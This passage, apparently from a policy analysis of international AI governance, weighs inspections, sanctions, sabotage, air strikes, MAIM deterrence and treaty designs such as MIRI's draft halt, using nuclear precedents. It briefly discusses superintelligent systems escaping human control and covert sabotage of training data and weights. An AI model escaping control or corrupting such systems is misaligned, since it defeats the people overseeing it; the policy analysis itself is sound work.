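Ansari thinks such devices could be breakable, provided tampering left marks that inspectors could find, as it does with the IAEA's seals. That standard is realistic for a state that stays in the agreement and admits inspectors, but it would not help against one that had expelled them.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites than the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues, mainly because the two papers define success differently. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors who cannot tell what a cluster is doing can always have it switched off. This would be an adequate fallback for a treaty that bans large training runs. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to check permitted work while it continues, and they say that inspected states will probably be able to evade the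 technical methods until research makes substantial progress. A coalition that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely on people and simple physical checks, or accept that some data centres would stand idle.

### The timing test for one hidden project

A state might secretly train an AI system that other states regard as dangerous. In the hopeful case, it has to build a new data centre for 100,000 chips, and satellites detect the construction after six months. In the pessimistic case, it has already hidden 10,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building, and an informant reports the project after three months. The figures are invented for illustration.

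| | Hopeful case | Pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Time the project needs (L) | 24 months | 4 months |
| Time to discover it (D) | 6 months | 3 months |
| Time to agree on a response (A) | 3 months | 4 months |
| Time to carry it out (E) | 3 months | 2 months |
| Time left over, L − (D + A + E) | 12 months | −5 months |

The coalition responds with a year to spare in the hopeful case but five months too late in the pessimistic one, even though it discovers the second project sooner. Better spying would not be enough in the pessimistic case, because the project takes four months and the coalition would need six to respond, even if it learned of the project on the first day.

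Treating discovery as a matter of chance gives a similar result. Suppose the coalition has a 10 per cent chance of finding the project in any month. In the hopeful case it must find the project within the first 18 months to leave time for a response, and it has a 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent, chance of doing so. In the pessimistic case the chance is zero. If the coalition had agreed on its response beforehand and could act within one month, it would have three months to find the project in the pessimistic case, and a 27 per cent chance of doing so. Also raising the monthly chance of discovery to 30 per cent would increase this to 66 per cent.

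## Stopping a state that goes ahead

Most of the measures governments have used against nuclear programmes take years, which is too slow for a coalition with one month to stop a secret AI project. The measures that work quickly can start a war.

### Cutting off trade and technology

The mildest response is to stop supplying the project. Canada ended its nuclear help to India after the 1974 test. France, which had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor, refused to aid Iraq's programme after Israel bombed the reactor in 1981 (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*). Both countries continued anyway. India developed its own versions of the Canadian reactors, and Iraq tried to enrich uranium at home.

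A cut-off would take even longer to slow an AI project, because the chips already in place would keep working. If a tenth of them failed each year and the state could replace none, it would still have 73 per cent of them after three years. A project that needed only four months would lose 3 or 4 per cent of its chips. A holdout that rented its computing power abroad would be more exposed, because the cloud company could close its account the same day.

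*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests a way to make a cut-off faster. Chips would stop working unless their cryptographic licences were regularly renewed, so they could be disabled remotely, like a stolen iPhone. If the licences lasted a month, a coalition could disable a holdout's chips within a month by refusing to renew them. Manufacturers could add this feature to some existing chips by updating their built-in software, though the paper does not claim that it would be unbreakable. A state that expected to be cut off would look for a way round the licences or buy chips that did not need them. American companies would issue the licences for most of today's chips, so the scheme could restrain America's customers but not the United States itself.

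### Sanctions and the states that never started

Sanctions punish a whole economy, for example by stopping loans, oil sales or access to banks, but they work slowly. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran did not accept strict limits until 2015. By then the number of its centrifuges had grown from a few hundred to about 19,000.

Cases like this make sanctions look less useful than they are, Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of American sanctions credible, so leaders considering a bomb could anticipate the penalty. Leaders whose countries depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, and they decided not to start. Only isolated, inward-looking governments, which sanctions could hurt least, went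 ahead. Miller tested this argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and on the histories of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way but had deterred states from starting new ones.

Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five start anyway and continue despite the sanctions. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would find five failures out of five and miss the 15 programmes that the threat of sanctions had prevented.

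The dates fit Miller's argument. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and that only a couple have done so since. Miller later expanded the argument into a book, and the reviewers in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe et al., 2019) found his case for sanctions convincing. But one of them, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the effect of American policy is hard to isolate because exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group at about the same time. Another, Andrew Coe, thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. He argued that if Washington had let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would have done the same for its own, so each needed the other's help to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bell et al. (2023) also count cooperation with Moscow among the policies that limited the spread, along with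 sanctions that deterred new programmes.

Malaysia could host large data centres but has no frontier AI project of its own, and Miller's finding suggests that a clear threat might keep such a country from starting one. It also suggests that threats are less likely to stop the United States and China, whose companies already have such projects. South Korea and Taiwan did give up nuclear weapons programmes they had already started, but they depended on American protection.

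A threat also has to come with a promise to spare states that comply, because a government that expects sanctions whatever it does has little reason to hold back. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) argued that Washington had undermined its own threats by punishing Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea even when they took steps to limit their programmes. In 2018, for example, the United States left the 2015 agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits.

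### Sabotage at Natanz

Sabotage can work faster than sanctions, and the attacker can deny it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither country has admitted responsibility. The worm took over the devices that controlled the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

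Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Those who think it was short point out that Natanz went on producing more enriched uranium each month during 2010. Once Iran knew about the worm, it could clean its computers, so the same attack would not work twice.

Saboteurs have also killed scientists. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters in 2026 that Israel's assassinations had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. "Knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Killing AI researchers might have less effect, because a competitor could learn much of what they knew from published papers, and AI systems already do part of their work.

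Sabotage can also make the next attack harder. In 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and Iran blamed saboteurs. That year it began digging tunnels under nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

### How much time air strikes have bought

| Attack | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Research reactor | Destroyed the reactor; Iraq then tried harder to build a bomb |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Reactor that had not started up | Syria never rebuilt it |
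| Iran, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Estimated time to a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Mostly conventional forces and industry | Estimate unchanged in May 2026 |

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when international law offers the least justification. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will therefore find it easier to justify an attack, but the attack is less likely to work.

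Israel's raid on Osirak is the most disputed case. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, writes that Iraq intended to learn from the reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons with it. After the raid, Iraq began a far more determined weapons effort and was close to being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. On this account, the raid helped create a larger danger than the one it removed. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq would have used what it learned at Osirak to run a larger reactor, and nobody can know how quickly that would have happened.

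The raid on Al Kibar was more successful. Syria had put everything in one place, as Iraq had at Osirak, and depended on foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state at this early stage may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A state that can already make fissile material can rebuild faster, and after an attack it has a stronger reason to want a bomb. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps gave similar reasons for doubting that strikes on Iran would work. Iran had spread its programme over many sites, might have other undiscovered ones, and had enough engineers to repair the damage.

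Israel and the United States tested this in June 2025, when their strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. American intelligence agencies had estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they put the figure at nine months to a year, Reuters reported the following May in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. The strikes therefore added about six months, or between three and nine comparing the ends of the two ranges. The estimate counts from when Iran tries to build a bomb, so the added time does not run out while Iran waits.

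By May, the second war, which began on 28 February 2026, had not changed the estimate. American forces had mostly attacked conventional targets, and the remaining uranium was probably too deep for their bombs to reach. By late November the war had killed 23 American service members, and Iran had choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. American analysts did not expect the strikes to make Iran more flexible in negotiations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

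The attacks also left other governments knowing much less about the programme. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that inspectors could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium or the whereabouts of another 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. In the timing test, the strikes added about six months to L, the time Iran would need, but may have added more to D, the time others would need to notice.

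Iran does not seem to have taken advantage of this so far. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed plants. Pickaxe Mountain is harder to judge. Bombers did not strike it in June 2025, and inspectors have never received the access they asked for. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026), satellite images show more traffic around the site than ever before but cannot show whether it contains centrifuges. Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026) reports that on 26 November Trump said the United States would "absolutely hit" the mountain if it resumed strikes, but had seen no "real activity" there.

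### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since taken charge of AI at Meta.

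Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build a superintelligence. The Americans might lose control of it, which would endanger China, or keep control and use it to dominate China. Chinese leaders therefore have a reason to wreck the project before it is finished, and American leaders would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. If both governments understand this, neither should expect to finish first, and neither has much reason to try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, with no need for a treaty.

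The paper arranges the possible attacks in order of severity.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages; hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data or weights; making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on a data centre or its power plant; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Missile strikes on a data centre or its power plant |
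| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to be enough to stop a rival's project in most cases. For deterrence to work, each government must be able to see what its rivals are building and must believe that they would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to agree beforehand on the order of steps they would take against a project, and to declare that they are ready to take them. They also want a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. Spies could provide some of this information and inspectors could provide more. A state that feared an attack on a harmless site would have a reason to let inspectors in. Data centres should be far from cities in case of an attack.

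The paper predicts that the stand-off will be stable because attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting one. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would be difficult to cool, and adding chips later would be even harder. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. The superpowers accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war it had started. The paper proposes a similar understanding that states will not build fortified data centres.

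The threat would supply the penalty that was missing from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. There, leaders put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, and a state that built alone gained 0.5. Let s be the chance that rivals wreck the project, and c the cost to the builder if they do. Building is worthwhile only if

(1 − s) × 0.5 > s × c

If a state would lose 0.1 from a wrecked project, rivals need a more than 83 per cent chance of wrecking the project to deter the state. If it would lose 0.5, a chance of a little over 50 per cent is enough. The steps least likely to start a war, such as spoiling one training run, also harm the state the least, so they deter it less than a missile strike on billions of dollars' worth of chips.

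### Red lines, bunkers and backups

Governments would first have to agree on what justifies an attack. The paper's main concern is AI systems that carry out all the research needed to design their successors, but it also predicts an attack whenever any rival considers a project too risky. In practice, the most alarmed government would decide, another case of the unilateralist's curse. The danger may also grow through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that inspections and agreed steps would reduce the guesswork. Inspections would help at declared sites, but a company could hand its research to AI systems without changing anything a satellite or a power meter could detect.

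A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but a state that reveals how it could corrupt a rival's training run helps the rival prevent the attack. The paper notes that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without faults, which would help to conceal sabotage. For the same reason, engineers might mistake a disappointing result for sabotage, and their government might retaliate against a state that had done nothing.

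The reply about bunkers is fairly convincing for large projects. Iran can hide a centrifuge hall under a mountain partly because the hall needs far less electricity than a frontier data centre. Burying a cluster of 100,000 chips and hiding its power supply would be much harder. But a state could divide the work among ten or more smaller sites. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, but the test described earlier missed every site below 10 megawatts. They accept that their arrangement may need AI inspectors if developers in future need fewer chips or can spread them out.

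Bombing a data centre also does not destroy copies of the weights kept elsewhere. The builder could resume from its last saved copy once it found enough chips, so an attack delays it only until then, and hardly at all if the model is finished and can run on a few dozen chips. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep their weights from a rival superpower, because the necessary security would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They want enough security to stop terrorists, and they seem content for the superpowers to have similar systems. That would make domination by one state less likely, but more states would have a system that might escape control.

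Most of MAIM's precautions are meant to stop an attack from growing into a war. A cyberattack on a remote data centre kills few people or none, and a government that has seen the list of steps is less likely to mistake it for the start of an invasion. The target may still retaliate with a step higher on the list, particularly if it believes that its survival depends on the project. A rival that doubted its sabotage would work might instead join the race that MAIM was designed to deter. The MIRI team fears that members of its proposed treaty would do the same.

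"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for superpowers. It relies on chip controls to stop terrorists and small hostile states, because a threat may not deter a reckless ruler. For a small state that refuses to cooperate, the question is whether a coalition would be prepared to attack it.

### Whether a coalition should use force

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that signatories of a ban may have to use military force, as a last resort, against a state determined to go ahead, and that preventing human extinction would justify even a war if that state chose to escalate. They want the signatories to make this clear beforehand. They present the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium but agree that states will break treaties not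 backed by the threat of force.

The precedent shows that a government will bomb another country to stop a technology it fears. It is weaker evidence that a limited strike stays limited, since the same countries were at war eight months later. It also shows how force can interfere with inspections. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, which twice followed IAEA findings. It has argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. In 1946, Moscow similarly feared that foreign inspectors would find targets for American bombers. A state might refuse to declare its data centres for the same reason.

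International law is another obstacle. The UN Charter permits force in self-defence against an armed attack, or with the approval of the Security Council. Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Grossi considers any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility a breach of the Charter, according to his November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian website Tabnak. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid on Osirak but did nothing about the raid on Al Kibar. The Council could authorise force in advance through a resolution banning superintelligence for every state, but a permanent member could veto it.

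How much danger of war a government should accept depends on how dangerous it thinks the AI project is. In the earlier illustration, a state that refrains while its rival builds expects −1.4 if the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent. Suppose that an attack has an 80 per cent chance of ending the project, that w is the chance of its causing a nuclear war, and that such a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, or −9. The attack is worthwhile if

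0.8 × 1.4 > 9 × w

so w must be below about 12 per cent. The limit rises with the believed risk.

| Believed risk of AI catastrophe | Highest chance of nuclear war worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 100% | 80% |

Much of the disagreement about force comes from this difference. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the bottom row, where almost any attack that is likely to succeed is worth the danger. A government in the top row would not attack if it saw a one-in-five chance of nuclear war. People in the bottom row may also think extinction far worse than a nuclear war, which would further raise the risk of war they would accept.

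The nuclear record suggests that a successful attack usually only delays a project, whereas the calculation assumes that the attack ends it. If each attack delayed a project by a year and carried a 5 per cent chance of a wider war, a coalition that wanted a ten-year delay would need ten attacks, with about a 40 per cent chance of a wider war overall. A delay of months could still be enough if the coalition used it to win over the holdout's government, or if a new government came to power in that time.

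### A holdout with nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed them. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examines attacks that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. It finds that states attacked when they thought the other side's bomb would seriously threaten their security, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter them. But almost none of the targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so that finding is poor evidence about how a government would treat China, Russia or the United States. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China already had the bomb, but neither country attacked.

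A nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian long-range bombers at several air bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival against an invasion. A government at peace would take a much greater step by firing missiles at a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Radar operators could not be sure the missiles carried conventional warheads, and they would have only minutes to decide.

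Sanctions also become much less effective. Miller found that they deter states that depend on the United States, a group that cannot include the United States itself. A coalition against Washington would have to do without the dollar, most of the world's AI chips and the American protection many of its members rely on. China depends on foreign chipmaking machines, but it can retaliate. When it restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the United States eased some of its own export controls in return. Russia has been under heavy Western sanctions since 2022 and is still fighting in Ukraine. It has few AI chips, so it could hardly lead a race. With stolen model weights, however, it would be a small holdout, and no state could safely bomb it.

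A nuclear-armed state can also shield a smaller holdout. The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, its first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Russia and China can veto any penalty there. A great power that sponsored an AI project in a friendly country could block sanctions in the same way, and an attack on the data centre might kill the sponsor's engineers.

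Covert sabotage is the most plausible way to slow a great power's project by force. The United States and China already hack each other's networks, and neither treats an intrusion as a reason for war. But each has thousands of engineers who could find the fault and start again, and a government that discovered the sabotage might move its best researchers into a more secretive project. Rivals could delay the work by some months this way, but they could not make the government give up.

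## Getting states to join and stay in

If nobody can force the United States or China to give up an AI project, an agreement will last only while both prefer keeping it to breaking it. Drafters have some influence over that preference through the rules they write. Under one treaty, a state that refuses to join can block everyone else for decades, while under another it only loses trade.

### Forty-four vetoes on a test ban

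The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only after 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The annex lists the states that took part in the negotiations and had a power or research reactor. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that included India, Israel and Pakistan, because they did not want to give up testing for good while those three remained free to test.

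By 2025, 35 of the 44 had ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, when 48 senators voted for it, short of the 67 needed.

A rule that every state must ratify is likely to fail even if each state is well disposed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs 44 particular states to ratify before it enters into force. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 per cent. If any 40 of them were enough, the chance would be 93 per cent. The rule also gives states a reason to wait. China cannot bring the treaty into force by ratifying while the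 United States stays out, so it gains little by going first. India is in the same position while China stays out.

Nuclear testing has almost stopped, even though the treaty banning it still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. From then until the end of 2025, only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, six times, are known to have tested, and none of the three had signed the treaty. The United States has accused Russia of very small secret tests, which are hard to detect. The signatories also pay for a network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean explosions, but they will have no right under the treaty to inspect a suspected test site until it takes effect.

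The treaty probably deserves only part of the credit. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, after more than 1,700 tests between them, and both could maintain their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments. They gave up little by stopping because they had already learned most of what they wanted to know. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, though his energy secretary said that this did not mean nuclear explosions. AI developers, by contrast, still expect to learn a great deal from the next training run. They would give up more in an informal halt, and it would be harder to sustain while a treaty awaited signatures.

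### Whose signature an AI agreement needs

Other treaties have set lower bars.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from opening to taking force |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Any 11 states with two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled gases | 15 months |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

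The long list had a purpose, since a state in an assurance game wants a promise that binds it only once its rival is bound too. The drafters of an AI agreement could meet this need by naming only the states whose refusal would make everyone else's restraint pointless. On present figures, those are the United States and China.

An agreement could also avoid naming states, as the Montreal Protocol did, and take effect once states with a set share of the world's AI computing power have joined. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of that power and China about 15 per cent. A two-thirds rule would have given the United States a veto but let the agreement start without China. A 90 per cent rule would have required both, and no other state would have had enough chips to block it. States would argue over how to count computing power, and the shares will change, but such a rule gives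 a veto only to the states that could do the most damage by refusing to join.

Taiwan is a harder problem because its factories make nearly all leading AI chips, but it is not a member of the UN, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The drafters would need some other arrangement, perhaps like the one that lets Taiwan belong to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory.

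### How the ozone treaty made it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the gases that damage the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these gases from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They later stopped exporting the gases to non-members and buying refrigerators and other products containing the gases from them. Non-members that met the treaty's limits were exempt from these trade bans. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped with their costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined.

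Barrett, whose work on weakest-link problems came up earlier, uses the protocol in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) as an example of a self-enforcing agreement, one that members have their own reasons to keep because no world government can make them. A simple example shows how trade limits can produce this result. Suppose there are ten equal countries, that joining costs each of them 3, and that trade with each of the other nine is worth 1. Members do not trade with outsiders. If k of the other nine have joined, a country that joins can trade with those k, while one that stays out can trade with the remaining 9 − k. Leaving aside what it gains from a healthier ozone layer, the country does better by joining if

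k − (9 − k) > 3

which means that k has to be at least 7. If fewer than six others have joined, it does better outside. The agreement can therefore settle with nobody in it or with everybody in it, and the task is to get past the tipping point. A rule that the treaty takes force with eight members does this, since a country can ratify early without paying anything until seven others have done the same. Any eight will do, so no single country can hold up the rest.

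Members also have to be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett argues that members of the CFC treaty had good reason to, because without trade limits CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back to members. An AI coalition would face similar competition from developers outside it. It could refuse both to sell chips to a holdout and to buy AI services from companies that trained their models there. Refusing to buy those services would hurt companies in a small country that wanted to export AI, but it would have little effect on a government that wanted a superintelligence for itself.

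Members have more to lose by cutting off trade with a holdout that has a large market. If each member would lose 5 by cutting off trade but valued the holdout's participation at only 4, it would keep trading. The American and Chinese markets are large enough for many members to make that choice.

The ozone problem was also easier because the United States, the most important member, did not need reassurance that others would act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. With AI, a state that stops alone may gain very little. Trade limits can make it expensive to refuse to join, but they do not remove the fear that keeps the two largest states from stopping first.

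### Restraint in exchange for access

The NPT offered its non-nuclear members peaceful nuclear technology in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI governance, adapts this exchange in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Under his proposal, the United States and its allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems widely, and to stop non-members from undercutting the first two. The leading states could use their control over the supply of advanced chips to encourage cooperation, by offering or withholding access.

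India's 1974 test showed that a buyer can turn peaceful technology to other uses. A government that receives chips to run a medical model could use them to train something else. The group could reduce this risk by selling access to models over the internet and keeping the chips at home. But a customer can lose that access overnight in a dispute over an unrelated matter, so a cautious government may prefer weaker systems of its own.

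In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager propose an "NPT+". States would keep the most dangerous technology from spreading, as under the NPT, and would also accept norms on how those who have it may use it. They consider this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. The norms would immediately limit the conduct of the states that keep the technology, which Article VI of the NPT has not done. But outsiders would still lack the technology itself and any assurance that the leaders will keep their word once they are far ahead.

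Under either scheme, the states that happened to be ahead when the rules were written would stay ahead, which was India's complaint about the NPT. China would also object to Chips for Peace because the group's founders would be China's rivals. China can also make outsiders a competing offer. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A country that can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to accept American conditions in return for access. If Beijing and Washington bid against each other for members, the conditions will probably weaken.

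### A draft agreement to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the MIRI Technical Governance Team propose a halt that would bind the United States and China first and then all other states, so that today's leaders would not keep what they deny to others. The two states would be the original members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement, and could later admit others with power over AI development. A small council could change the rules quickly when the technology changes, but most states would be joining an agreement run by two governments.

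The draft sorts new training runs by size. The last column of the table shows how long each would take on 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored site, at the chip speed used in the earlier examples.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
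| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

The agreement's training limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a company could not legally train a comparable model under the agreement, although people could keep using existing ones. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and too high a limit could be disastrous.

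Members would find existing chips, gather them in monitored sites and track every new one from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would search for missing chips with the methods described earlier, including sales records and short-notice inspections. Each side would assume that the other was hiding chips, so the draft does not rely on owners to come forward. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. If engineers developed reliable devices to monitor them from inside, inspectors could visit less often and allow more kinds of work.

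The draft also restricts research, which most governments would find harder to accept. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because algorithms would otherwise keep improving. At the threefold yearly rate used earlier, three more years of research would cut the time 16 chips need to train a given model from five years to about 67 days, and inspectors would have to look for such training in ordinary offices. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

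The restrictions would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or helps people evade inspection, but not specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. But separating general from specialised research is much harder than setting a limit on chips. A method that makes a model of proteins cheaper to train might do the same for a language model, and the researcher might not know this until after discovering it.

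States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members could also impose sanctions and visa bans and, if these failed, directly disrupt a state's AI project. States that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. A small state would face the same mix of rewards and penalties as under the Montreal Protocol, plus the threat of sabotage.

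The halt would last until researchers had a record of solving AI control problems over several years and governments had dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues list its drawbacks: useful AI would not be built, the United States would lose its lead, secrets might leak to inspectors, and governments could abuse their surveillance powers. They think a race would do more harm. A poor country might still object that it had no part in the race but would lose future medicines and cheap expertise under the halt. Unlike the NPT, the halt would formally apply the same rule to every state, but companies that had already trained large models could keep selling them while newcomers could not train their own.

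### An alliance against a technology

The MIRI team prefers to compare its plan with a wartime alliance. *The Coalition* (2025) points out that non-proliferation keeps a weapon out of the wrong hands, whereas the proposed agreement would keep anyone from building one. It lists rivals who fought a common enemy together, including Britain and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. It argues that states that saw superintelligence as an equal threat would also put aside their quarrels and accept heavy costs. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of American national income each year.

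The examples support the claim that enemies can cooperate, but their alliances were short. By the dates MIRI gives, none of the seven lasted more than ten years, and most lasted six or less, while the halt might have to last for decades. When their alliance ended, the Nationalists and Communists returned to their civil war. The members also had an enemy whose armies they could see. MIRI acknowledges the possible objection that superintelligence is not a clear or external threat, and expects the danger to become more obvious with time. If it becomes obvious only after somebody has built a dangerous system, the alliance will form too late.

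### Would two great powers be enough?

If only the United States halted, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher and colleagues. If both countries halted but did not try to restrain anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Both figures are for reaching the present frontier, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is. The two countries could probably start an agreement by themselves, but they would need other states to join to sustain it.

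The case for starting with two states is that few others could resist them together. They have about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly every country trades heavily with at least one of them. In the ten-country example, two members with that much weight would bring the others past the tipping point alone. The NPT began in a similar way, when the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it and then pressed their allies to sign. To cut off a third state, the two states would still need the Netherlands to withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan to withhold chips. Russia could also refuse to join without much fear of force.

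The two governments would also have to trust each other not to leave suddenly, because a member that withdrew would still have its chips. With a million H100s, which both the United States and China have, it could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. That run would be a thousand times the draft's ceiling, and it would finish well before the end of a three-month notice period like the NPT's. The agreement could require a departing member to keep its chips switched off under inspection during the notice period, but a government in a hurry might ignore the rule.

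Scher and colleagues considered having members scrap their chips and the factories that make them, which could add a decade or more to the time needed to break out. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing AI. Keeping the hardware makes the agreement more attractive to join but also easier to abandon. They expect inspections and a firm will to enforce the rules to be enough against rogue states, but that does not address the United States or China. They admit that leaders may one day weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

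### Objections about Beijing and Washington

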